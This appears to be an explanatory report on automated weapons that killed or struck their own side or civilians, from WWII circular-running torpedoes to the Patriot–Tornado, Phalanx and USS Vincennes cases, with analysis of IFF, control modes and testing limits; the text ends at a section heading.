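# Automated weapon accidents against their own side, and what testing learned from them

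## How automated weapons choose targets, and how they are tested

Automated weapons use machines to find, track or engage targets. A person may approve each shot, supervise, or not be involved at all. These weapons include homing torpedoes, radar-directed guns and air defence missiles, and since the Second World War several have killed their own operators, allied troops or civilians. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado jet descending towards its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes on radar transmitters), and the battery's soldiers fired in self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

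Militaries use the word fratricide for a force's mistaken attack on its own or allied people or equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, attributed 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to fratricide. It suggested that 15 to 20 percent may have been normal in earlier wars, far above the 2 percent that military writers used to quote. These figures cover every kind of weapon, so they don't show how much fratricide automation causes.

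### From detection to firing

The Office of Technology Assessment breaks an attack into detecting something, classifying it, identifying it as an enemy, deciding to attack, and firing. A computer-run weapon adds the step of forming a track near the start, and some missiles can be aborted after they are fired.

A radar echo, a patch of heat or a noise in the water shows only that something seems to be there. The computer then links successive echoes that fit one moving object and opens a track, a running record of that object's position, speed, height and assumed identity. All the later steps use the track. If interference produces a track where the sky is empty, those steps still run as normal, but on bad input. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an engineering psychologist's account of more than 35 years with the Patriot missile system, describes this happening to an American unit in 2003.

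Classification determines what kind of object a track represents, and identification determines whose it is. On land, classification can involve a long series of increasingly specific distinctions: rock or vehicle, wheels or tracks, tank or troop carrier, American-built or foreign. In the air, the computer compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria for categories such as aircraft and ballistic missiles.

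The Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of a friendly radio reply. The British board of inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the system from misclassifying it.

### IFF and the meaning of silence

The radio reply comes from a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator pointed the same way as the radar sends a coded query. A transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded answer, and the operator's screen marks the track as a friend.

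The Mark XII, the version in service when the Office of Technology Assessment wrote, sends queries at 1.03 GHz and receives replies at 1.09 GHz. In its simpler modes, the query is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them indicates the mode: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2 and 8 for Mode 3. The reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible replies.

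An enemy could copy a scheme like that, so Mode 4 adds encryption. Its query carries up to 32 pulses of enciphered data, and the transponder ignores any query that fails the check, which stops an enemy from locating aircraft by sending queries of their own. Fresh keys must be distributed and loaded regularly, which some US Army air defence units in Europe found so onerous that it stifled their training. Newer encrypted modes that work on the same principle have since replaced Mode 4.

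Encryption also makes a missing reply harder to interpret. An enemy bomber will not reply, but neither will a friendly aircraft with an out-of-date key or a dead transponder. Even a friendly aircraft with a working transponder may get no valid reply through if the missile battery has not loaded the right codes. In the Tornado case, the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the Patriot battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded.

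When one side controls the sky, most of the aircraft that don't answer its IFF signals may be its own. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 aircraft cross a battery's area, 990 of them friendly, and 2 percent of the friendly ones don't answer. That makes about 20 silent friendly aircraft. If all 10 enemy aircraft are silent too, about two-thirds of the silent aircraft are friendly, even though IFF worked for 98 percent of friendly aircraft.

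### Deciding to fire

Rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may shoot, determine what happens to a track like that. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts two cases. Defenders of an aircraft carrier treat an approaching unknown as hostile until proven otherwise, because a single attacker that gets through could disable the ship. Fighters defending a wide area in several layers treat an unknown as possibly friendly, because the next layer will have another chance to shoot it down.

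The reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *F* the loss from killing a friend and *L* the loss from letting an enemy through. Firing has the lower expected loss when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If losing the carrier counts 99 times as heavily as losing one friendly jet, the threshold for firing is a 1 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile. If missing an enemy counts only a quarter as heavily as killing a friend, the threshold is 80 percent. The silent aircraft in the example above has a one-in-three chance of being hostile, so the same sensor data would lead the weapon to fire under the first rule but not the second.

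Crews do not calculate like this, and fear shifts the threshold. In air defence training, gunners who had just come under simulated attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. The crews of the shortest-range guns made identification errors most often, because they could not engage a jet until it was very close.

Modern ordnance nearly always goes where a person or machine aimed it, so the mistake behind an accident has usually happened by the time the weapon fires. An operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight, but cannot stop a shell once it is fired.

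### Where the person acts

Three control modes differ in how much of this sequence a person carries out.

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Person, using sensors | Machine | Machine |
| Classify and identify | Person | Machine proposes, person can check | Machine, person can check if time allows |
| Decide | Person | Person approves or refuses | Machine, person can veto |
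| Fire | Person | Machine, after approval | Machine, unless a person stops it |
| If the person does nothing | No shot | No shot | Shot |

The bottom row matters most because if the operator is distracted or confused and does nothing, the weapon holds fire in semi-automatic mode but can still fire in automatic mode. Engineers call the operator's job in automatic mode supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching, and stepping in when needed. Hawley argues that people are very poor at it because they must stay alert through hours in which nothing happens and then judge correctly within seconds.

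The mode is often a setting rather than a fixed property of the weapon. The Patriot, for example, has a switch for it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the newer example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out an entire mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The analysis also roughly matches the Pentagon's categories to the looser phrases used in public debate, with a "semi-autonomous" weapon having a human "in the loop" and an "operator-supervised" one having a human "on the loop".

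Approval can also involve less human judgment than the table suggests. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Automation bias is psychologists' term for unwarranted reliance on a machine's report. When it is strong, a semi-automatic weapon behaves much like an automatic one. Hawley calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

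### Three kinds of failure

In some accidents, a part breaks and the weapon moves or fires without a command. The natural safeguard is mechanical, either a better part or a physical stop that keeps the barrel from pointing at friendly positions whatever the computer commands.

In some accidents, no part fails, but the system mistakes a friend for an enemy. Mechanical stops and stronger parts don't prevent these accidents, because the weapon is firing as designed at a target it has misclassified. Tighter classification criteria or a second source of identification helps.

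Sometimes the system's data are right but the crew misreads them, for instance by reporting that a climbing aircraft is descending. These errors come from displays, training and stress, so a more accurate radar would not prevent them.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons used "malfunction" in its strict sense, to mean only a broken part. In the passage that the Federation of American Scientists published, the directive lists malfunctions separately from human error, failures of human-machine interaction and software coding errors.

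A weapon can misidentify a target even when every component meets its specification, because the specification may be too loose for where the weapon is deployed. The Patriot's criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Its list of contributory factors includes no broken component in the Patriot, although a part in the Tornado had failed that night.

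The Office of Technology Assessment found that very few fratricides result from mechanical malfunction alone. It reproduces an Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which attributes 45 percent to poor coordination, 26 percent to misidentified targets and 19 percent to inexperience, and leaves 10 percent unexplained. The low share for mechanical causes may not apply to guns that aim themselves, because that evidence comes mostly from weapons that people aimed, and a broken part can do far more harm in a gun that aims itself.

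On 6 December 2026, two days after an American F-16 was lost to another US aircraft, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). He said the reason was that troops deserve "the most accurate terminology". Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, wrote that it was unclear whether the change reflects precision or framing.

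The new phrase is less precise in one respect, because a gun that swings round when a part breaks has not targeted anyone, correctly or incorrectly. The rest of this report uses "fratricide", which refers to the result, whatever the cause. The term does not cover civilian deaths, which must be stated separately.

### What each stage of testing can show

Hazard analysis comes first and is done mostly on paper. Engineers list the ways a weapon could hurt people, estimate how severe and likely each one is, and add safeguards against the worst. This can reveal dangers before any hardware exists, but it misses any that nobody on the team imagined. For a new design, the estimates of likelihood are also partly guesses.

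In a developmental test, engineers check whether the system meets its specification. This is good for finding weak parts and software that departs from its instructions, but poorly suited to finding errors in the specification itself. For example, a Patriot that labelled the Tornado's flight profile as a missile would have passed a test against its specification.

In an operational test, ordinary crews use the system in realistic conditions to show whether it works and is safe. Testers mostly discover misread displays and misplaced trust at this stage, because these problems only appear with a real crew under pressure. But the test can only reveal problems that its scenarios provoke, so a trial that keeps to its script could miss some. Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed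 from the script and operators met situations they had never trained for.

The number of trials also limits what both kinds of test can show. If a system handles 300 independent friendly passes without a misidentification, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would misidentify about 100 of 10,000 friendly flights.

To protect people during live-fire trials, range safety staff clear the area that rounds could reach, limit where the weapon may point, and give an officer the power to stop the trial. These measures can reveal a weapon that strays outside its limits, but they cannot show what the same fault would do in a crowded firing line, because they keep people out of the way.

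Requalification means testing a weapon again before it returns to service after a failure, repair or change. It can show whether a repair worked and whether it caused problems with anything else on the checklist, but it cannot reveal a fault that the checklist doesn't cover. Routine checks have the same weakness. The Tornado's encrypted IFF passed its check on the ground before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

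A change in a weapon's operating environment can matter as much as a change in its design, so the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) tells officials to watch for changes in either that call for more testing.

Hawley writes that in American practice, most serious evaluation waits until formal test events near the end of development, when little time or money remains for redesign. Problems found in testing can also go uncorrected. Operational tests after the 1991 Gulf War produced some of the same kinds of incident that killed aircrew in 2003, but the Army did not act on the results.

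## Torpedoes and automatic guns that struck their own side, 1943–1996

Torpedoes were among the first automated weapons to kill the people who launched them. In the Second World War, a submarine's crew picked the target, set the torpedo's course and fired, but could not steer the torpedo or call it back afterwards. Later, engineers built guns that used radar and a computer to aim automatically and, in some modes, to open fire without a person.

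### How a torpedo comes back

The earliest torpedoes could only run straight, so the crew had to aim the whole vessel. By the First World War, as Amusing Planet (2019) explains, a torpedo could leave its tube in one direction and then turn onto another. The crew set the size of that turn, known as the gyro angle, before firing.

The turn depends on a gyroscope, a fast-spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing the same way while the torpedo turns around it. A steering engine moves the rudder whenever the torpedo's heading, measured against the gyroscope, differs from the set course, and centres the rudder when they match. In the American Mark 18 electric torpedo, compressed air spun the gyroscope and drove the steering and depth controls, according to the textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*.

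If the gyroscope stops or topples, the steering engine has nothing reliable to steer by. The rudder may stay hard over, and the torpedo then circles back towards the submarine. Sailors called this a circular run. A jammed rudder can cause one even when the gyroscope is working.

A mistake in the torpedo room can also make a torpedo go astray. In September 1942, a torpedo from the American submarine USS Sargo took a random course and exploded off the submarine's stern. A crewman then found its gyroscope still in the storage can. The wreck divers Chatterton, Kohler and Yurga (2009) include the episode in *The Fate of the U-869 Reexamined, Part III*.

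### USS Tang, October 1944

On the night of 24–25 October 1944, USS Tang had two torpedoes left after attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait. The submarine withdrew 10,000 yards, and its crew spent about an hour checking both. They pulled the torpedoes partly out of their tubes, inspected the gyroscopes and confirmed that the steering mechanism moved freely. Tang then returned on the surface to sink a damaged transport.

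The U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a war damage report based largely on survivors' accounts, describes what followed. The captain, Richard O'Kane, pointed the submarine so that the torpedoes would not need to turn (a gyro angle of zero). The first ran true. The second curved sharply left as soon as it left the tube, broke the surface and kept turning. O'Kane called for emergency speed and tried to swing the submarine clear, but the torpedo hit near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. The roster with the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)* has 87 names. Nine of the men survived, all as prisoners of war.

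The crew had set no turn, so a fault must have made the torpedo turn. Nobody could examine the torpedo afterwards, and the Navy's report attributes the turn to a malfunction without naming a part. A failed gyroscope and a jammed rudder would have looked the same from the bridge. The hour of checks had revealed neither fault, but such checks could not reproduce the jolt of a launch.

The warhead had a safeguard against exploding close to the submarine. Water flowing past the torpedo turned a small impeller, which armed the warhead through a set of gears after about 200 yards of travel, or 12 seconds at 29 knots. On a straight run, the torpedo was therefore about 200 yards from the submarine when it armed.

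But the impeller measured how far the torpedo had travelled, which is much more than its distance from the submarine when the path is curved. At 29 knots a torpedo covers about 16 yards a second, so Tang's torpedo travelled roughly 325 yards in its 20 seconds. If that was close to one full circle, the circle was about 100 yards across. The warhead would have armed about three-fifths of the way round, when the torpedo was already heading back.

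More generally, a torpedo that circles with diameter *d* returns after travelling π*d*. An arming run of length *a* protects a submarine that stays near the launch point only if

π*d* < *a*.

A 200-yard arming run protects a submarine only against torpedoes that circle back in circles less than about 64 yards across. A 400-yard run would have left Tang's last torpedo unarmed when it hit, and Tang's other shots that night, at ranges of 600 to 1,400 yards, would still have worked. But the longer run would have ruled out very close shots, such as one at an escort charging the submarine, and would not have protected against a circle wider than about 127 yards.

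The damage report lists four lessons from the loss, all about flooding and escape. A footnote about the weapon itself mentions that the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was developing a device to prevent circular runs.

### How common circular runs were

The US Navy believes that USS Tullibee, like Tang, was sunk by its own torpedo. It sank in March 1944, and only one of its crew survived. The British cruiser HMS Trinidad also hit itself with a torpedo, which killed 32 of its crew. Chatterton and colleagues write that investigators suspected extreme cold had affected the torpedo's gyroscope.

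They also list at least ten other American submarines whose torpedoes circled back but missed. One passed directly over the engine room of USS Trigger. Several crews escaped by diving, which worked because a torpedo set to hit a ship's hull normally runs shallow. Tang was on the surface and had only 20 seconds before the torpedo hit.

That list can't give a failure rate, since it doesn't say how many torpedoes ran normally. It also probably misses some of the worst cases, because when a submarine was lost with everyone aboard, no one was left to report the cause. Tullibee's loss might have remained unexplained without its one survivor.

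By early 1944, American engineers had fixed most of the well-known faults of the Mark 14, the submarine force's standard torpedo. But the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3* describes the torpedo's tendency to circle as a problem that was never completely solved. No American submarine, however, is known to have sunk because of a circling Mark 14. The torpedo that sank Tang was a newer Mark 18, and the type that hit Tullibee is unknown.

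### Homing torpedoes and the missing U-boats

A homing torpedo can turn back towards the submarine that fired it even when all its parts are working. Underwater microphones in its nose pick up the sound of a ship's propellers, and the steering engine turns the torpedo towards the louder side. Germany's T-5, which entered service in 1943, worked this way. Crews that fired it no longer had to predict exactly where a turning ship would be.

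The T-5 had no equivalent of IFF, so it could not distinguish an enemy's propellers from those of the submarine that had fired it. If the target got away, the torpedo searched for another sound, and the nearest might be its own submarine.

German commanders knew of the danger, and in January 1944 they ordered any submarine that crash-dived after firing an acoustic torpedo from a bow tube to reach 30 metres as quickly as possible. Another order, preserved by the U-boat Archive, required crews attacking a ship passing overhead to go to at least 50 metres directly after firing. Diving deep put the submarine below the torpedo, which was homing on ships at the surface.

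The orders are good evidence that the navy feared such accidents, but weaker evidence that any particular submarine sank in one. Chatterton and colleagues name U-47, U-305, U-377 and U-972 as probable victims of circular runs, but admit that nobody can be sure without survivors or wreckage. A homing torpedo cannot explain the loss of U-47, which disappeared in March 1941, more than two years before the T-5 entered service.

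Robert Coppock, a U-boat specialist at the British Ministry of Defence, implied to the divers that his office knew of five submarines hit by their own torpedoes. He believed a T-5 was responsible each time. His view deserves some weight because he was then checking every credited Atlantic sinking against German and Italian records. McKee (1991), in *Some Revisionist History in the Battle of the Atlantic*, reported that this work had changed about 60 credits, or 9 percent of the total. However, McKee's short summary of the changes mentions no submarine sunk by its own torpedo, and Coppock's remark reached print only through the divers.

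The best-studied case is U-869, which divers found about 60 miles off New Jersey in 1991. The official history credits two American escort ships, USS Howard D. Crow and USS Koiner, with sinking it on 11 February 1945. The divers think one of its own T-5s had already blown open the control room and sunk it.

The divers' argument starts from two areas of damage. Near the stern, something had pushed the hull inwards, as depth charges do. At the control room, one side of the hull was gone and the steel around the hole was bent outwards. All the outer hatches had blown open, which the divers take to mean that the submarine was still full of air when the larger explosion happened. The escorts' captains had seen only a little oil after their attacks and concluded that they were bombing a wreck.

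Coast Guard historians rejected the theory because the submarine had two areas of damage, according to the divers. That objection is weak if the escorts attacked a submarine that had already sunk, and such mistakes did happen. McKee describes British ships that depth-charged the wreck of U-247 and received credit for sinking a different submarine.

The larger gap in the divers' theory is that nobody has found evidence that U-869 fired a torpedo that day or had a target. Explosives experts also told the divers that steel bent outwards meant an explosion inside the hull, so the divers had to suppose that the warhead's shape carried the blast inwards. The divers don't consider their case strong enough to rewrite the official history. Even if a T-5 did sink U-869, the wreck does not show whether the torpedo homed on the submarine's propellers or circled because a part failed.

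Losses of this kind are probable, given the German orders and the way the torpedo worked, but each individual attribution is open to dispute.

### What designers added to torpedoes

After the war, American designers built some of these precautions into the weapon. Crews could set the shallowest and deepest levels at which the Mark 35 homing torpedo would search for a target, so a ship hunting a submarine could set the upper limit below its own hull. The specification also included an "anti-circular feature" to stop the torpedo from turning back on the vessel that launched it, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

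Devices of this kind typically compare the torpedo's heading with its course at launch. If the torpedo turns too far, they shut it down or keep the warhead unarmed. They can protect against both a jammed rudder and a torpedo that homes in on the wrong propellers. The device needs its own direction sensor, because if it shares the steering gyroscope, a fault in that gyroscope can both send the torpedo in a circle and keep the device from detecting the turn.

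A turn limit also has a tactical drawback, because a homing torpedo may need to double back after a target it has missed. A depth limit has a similar one, since an enemy submarine above the search ceiling is safe too.

### The Sergeant York gun

An automatic gun poses a different danger because it can turn and point at people nearby. The US Army's M247 Sergeant York became notorious for this in the 1980s. It was meant to protect tank units from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had two 40 mm guns mounted on an old tank hull and a radar adapted from a fighter jet's.

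In the best-known story about the gun, which comes from press reports, the Army was demonstrating it to American and British officers in early 1982 when the turret swung towards the stand where they were watching. People dived for cover, but the gun did not fire at them. A company representative reportedly blamed water that had got into the electronics when someone washed the vehicle.

If that explanation is right, a component failure caused the incident, and more accurate target recognition would not have prevented it. A physical stop that kept the gun from turning toward the stand would have prevented it, as would keeping spectators outside the area the gun could reach.

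In another story, the radar locked on to a latrine fan. This is plausible, because radars can recognise a hovering helicopter by the way its spinning blades alter the echo, and a fan also has spinning blades. But one anecdote isn't enough to calculate an error rate, which would require knowing how many hours the radar had searched and how often it had picked the wrong object.

The operational tests of 1985 are better documented. Soldiers operated the gun against aircraft in mock battles, and the Pentagon's new independent test office assessed the results. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. He concluded that the gun was only marginally better than existing defences and not worth the extra cost. By then, Soviet helicopters could also attack from beyond its range.

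Weinberger's documented reason for ending the programme was therefore the gun's performance against enemies, not its danger to bystanders, although people sometimes tell the story as if the turret or the latrine fan had ended it.

### How Phalanx works

Phalanx, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radars and a computer in a single mount that sailors can bolt to a clear patch of deck. The US Navy installed the first production guns on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980.

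An essay on NavWeaps describes how the gun works in automatic mode. A search radar picks up an object at about 10 nautical miles, and the computer starts tracking it. The computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within limits that the operator can adjust. If the object passes these checks, a second radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles.

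The second radar tracks the outgoing bullets as well as the target. The computer calculates how far the bullets will miss by and moves the gun to reduce that distance to zero while still firing. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, it may make the gun about ten times as lethal.

The loop corrects only the aim, so if the computer has selected a friendly aircraft, the feedback brings the bullets onto it more quickly.

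Phalanx also doesn't use IFF, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship can pass all the computer's checks for a target, even if its transponder is working. The radar in the first version, Block 0, could mistake the speed of a helicopter's rotor blades for that of the whole helicopter, which then seemed to be approaching much faster than it was. Naval Gazing writes that a new radar in the next version, Block 1, solved this.

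Speed is the main argument for automatic fire. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, covers the last 2,000 yards in about six seconds. The gun takes about three seconds to respond to a new target, which leaves very little time for a person to study a display and decide.

A veto is just as hard to use in time. Block 0 fired 50 rounds a second and could be set to fire bursts of 60. Such a burst lasted just over a second, so a veto had to come before it began.

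The Navy tested Phalanx extensively before it entered service. In 1975 testers fired several kinds of missile at an old destroyer carrying a prototype, and the prototype shot them all down. Trials on another destroyer in 1977 showed that the gun was more reliable than required and could pick out small missile-like targets near islands, even under heavy jamming. These results, from NavWeaps' technical entry on the gun, are strong evidence that Phalanx could hit missiles, but they don't show how it would behave with a friendly aircraft in range or another ship behind the target.

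### USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima, 1989

On 11 October 1989, bullets from the Phalanx on the cargo ship USS El Paso hit the assault ship USS Iwo Jima during a gunnery exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia. They killed Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, Iwo Jima's navigator, and injured another sailor.

The Navy confirmed that the bullets came from El Paso's gun. Early news coverage did not report which mode the gun was in, who had ordered it to fire, or any change to the gun or to exercise rules. According to an unofficial account often repeated since, the gun had already hit its target drone and fired again as the drone fell, with Iwo Jima in the line of fire. That would fit how the gun works, because its computer keeps treating an object as a threat until the object disappears from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction.

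In any mode, Phalanx's bullets are a hazard well beyond the target. The gun has a maximum effective range of 1,625 yards, but its bullets can fly about 6,000 yards. They contain no explosive and don't destroy themselves in the air. A safe exercise therefore needs a clear area more than three times as deep as the gun's effective range.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the group, and a British destroyer shot it down. Missouri had launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. Jarrett's Phalanx gun, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four bullets struck Missouri.

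This account comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. In automatic mode the gun could fire without an order, and the account doesn't mention one. Most of the bullets had lost so much energy that they only dented the ship, but one went through a thin metal wall and crossed a guest cabin. The department reported no casualties.

Naval Gazing, citing the historian Paul Stilwell, instead places the burst a few hours after the Silkworm attack, when another missile warning had led Missouri to fire chaff, and adds that one man was slightly injured. The two accounts agree on the automatic mode, the chaff and the number of hits.

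The department attributes the burst to a malfunction but does not identify it. Its investigators were tracing soldiers' and sailors' exposure to depleted uranium, a metal used in some of the ammunition, so they had little reason to examine the gun's computer. Phalanx checks that a target is moving above a minimum speed. Chaff soon slows and drifts with the wind, so it should fail that check, which gives some support to the malfunction explanation. But an operator could change the minimum, and the account doesn't give the setting. If it was too low, the gun could have fired without malfunctioning.

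Coordination between the ships also mattered, because the chaff Missouri's crew launched to protect their ship created a radar target close to it, within view of another ship's automatic gun. The department mentions no later change to the gun, its settings or the use of chaff near other ships.

### Yuugiri and the A-6, 1996

The Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 Intruder on 4 June 1996, during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a target for the ship's automatic Phalanx gun. The radar locked on to the jet instead, and the gun set it on fire. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from Yuugiri rescued them within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face.

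Early reports blamed a mechanical failure. According to NavWeaps, a review board later found that the gun was under manual control and that Yuugiri's gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the A-6 was out of the area the gun could cover. The radar had selected the wrong object, and the officer's order should have been the last safeguard against that error.

The exercise made that mistake easier to make. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* explains that it was meant to show how quickly the crew could respond. They first had to identify the jet, which they must not hit, and then switch under time pressure to finding and firing on the target behind it.

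Sources still disagree about how far the target was behind the jet. American officials put the distance at about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese defence official put it at 100 metres. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), a user-edited entry, gives 5.5 to 6 kilometres.

The gun's effective range is about 1,490 metres, so its coverage is at most about 3 kilometres across. With 2.5 miles (roughly 4 kilometres) of cable, the jet would leave this area before the target entered it. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, or about 175 metres a second, the target would pass the ship some 23 seconds after the jet. With 100 metres of cable, the target would pass about half a second after the jet. Both would be inside the area together for nearly the whole pass, and no order to fire would have been safe.

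The board's finding implies that the officer could have waited, which makes more sense if the cable was long. But this inference doesn't settle the question.

Gunners had known for decades that a radar might lock on to something other than the target in a towed-target exercise. The NavWeaps essay describes a case from 1967 on the destroyer USS Halsey Powell, where its writer served. Although the operators had been warned of the problem, the ship's gun director locked on to the tow cable and began following it towards the aircraft. A shell cut the cable about halfway along.

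### Firing cut-outs and what changed afterwards

Naval gun designers had long guarded against a gun hitting its own ship. Unlike a physical stop, a safeguard called a firing cut-out lets the barrel swing through a forbidden direction but interrupts the firing circuit while the barrel points there.

According to NavWeaps, Phalanx has both software limits and physical stops to keep it from firing into the ship's own structure. The physical stops are the stronger safeguard. If a software limit runs on the computer that aims the gun, one fault can disable both the limit and the aiming, but the physical stop would still hold. The lack of physical stops mattered in 2007, when an anti-aircraft gun killed soldiers at Lohatlha in South Africa.

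These limits could not have prevented any of the three Phalanx accidents. A ship's mast always lies in the same direction from its gun, so designers can block that direction permanently. To protect another ship or an aircraft, the crew would have to block a new sector each time it moved, or the gun would need a continuous feed of friendly positions. Early versions of Phalanx would have had difficulty receiving this feed because they were not connected to the ship's wider self-defence system.

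Blocking a sector for Missouri would have left only a small gap in Phalanx's coverage, because a battleship 270 metres long takes up less than 5 degrees of the horizon at two miles. The crew would still have had to keep updating the sector during a missile attack, and accept that Phalanx could not fire at a missile coming from that direction.

A simpler hold-fire rule is to keep the gun in standby until there is a threat. The frigate USS Stark kept its Phalanx automatic gun in standby in the Persian Gulf in May 1987 because of the risk that it would fire at the wrong target. An Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the gun never fired. Standby prevents accidental shots only until the crew turns it off, and they must recognise an attack early enough to do so.

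The clearest documented response to the three accidents came from Japan, which temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises after Yuugiri shot down the A-6. The ban removed the danger while it lasted but did not fix the procedure. The published accounts do not mention a new minimum tow distance, or a rule that someone must confirm what the radar has locked on to before giving the order to fire.

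The US Navy later added an infrared camera to Phalanx, in the Block 1B version first fitted to a ship in 1999. The War Zone points out that the camera lets operators identify a target by eye. This would have been useful on Yuugiri even though the weather was clear. A sailor on deck could see both the jet and the target but not which of them the gun was tracking, which a camera aligned with the barrel would have shown.

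The camera's main purpose was to let Phalanx find and hit small boats and other surface targets, so it should not be credited to the 1996 accident. It helps only if someone looks at the picture before the gun fires, so it offers less protection in automatic mode.

When the US Army adapted Phalanx in 2005 to defend bases in Iraq against rockets and mortars, designers dealt more directly with stray bullets. The land version fires explosive rounds that self-destruct in the air if they miss, to reduce the danger to friendly troops and civilians below. The naval gun still fires solid projectiles, which can hit a ship well beyond the target.

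## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 civilians on board. The plane, an Airbus A300, was on a scheduled half-hour flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai.

The shootdown matters to the history of automated weapons because the ship's computers held the right data about the aircraft while the crew believed otherwise. It was not fratricide, because the airliner was not on the ship's side. The investigation led the US Navy to study how crews read a weapon's displays and make decisions under stress.

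Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar, computers and missiles and can track several hundred aircraft at once. Aegis gave the crew tracks and data, but the crew decided what each aircraft was and whether to fire. Aegis ships are still in service, and in 2024 one of them, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy jet.

Most of what is known about the minutes before launch comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the investigation. His team could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar measurements and the buttons most of the operators pressed.

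### The seven minutes before the missiles hit

Iranian gunboats had been challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz that morning. After one gunboat fired towards Vincennes's helicopter, the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. The fighting was still going on when Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17, from an airport that was also a military airfield.

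The crew had reasons to fear an attack from Bandar Abbas. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. A crew judging by this experience would expect a challenged aircraft to be military, although more than 1,000 civil flights crossed the region every week.

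Vincennes's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it as unknown and assumed hostile. At 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a military IFF reply from it, and other operators repeated that it was an F-14. The ship's forward gun then jammed. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots and leaned so far that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

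The captain, Will Rogers, told the task force commander that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no usable live data from the ship and could not check the identification, so his approval added little protection. An officer in the control room jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

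Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. The ship fired its first missile about a minute and a half later, when the aircraft was 10 miles away.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What the crew did or later remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2,500 | Several operators were following the track |
| 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reported an F-14 |
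| 29 | 7,000 | A radio warning gave the altitude as 7,000 feet |
| 20 | 10,000 | A radio warning gave 10,000 feet, and Rogers held fire |
| 15 | 11,000 | An air controller later remembered 7,700 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | The first missile launched, and an operator later remembered 7,800 feet |
| 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hit |

The altitudes given for the airliner in the ship's radio warnings rose from 4,000 to 10,000 feet in about three minutes. Operators were broadcasting these correct figures shortly before others in the same room reported that it was diving.

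### A military reply from the wrong place

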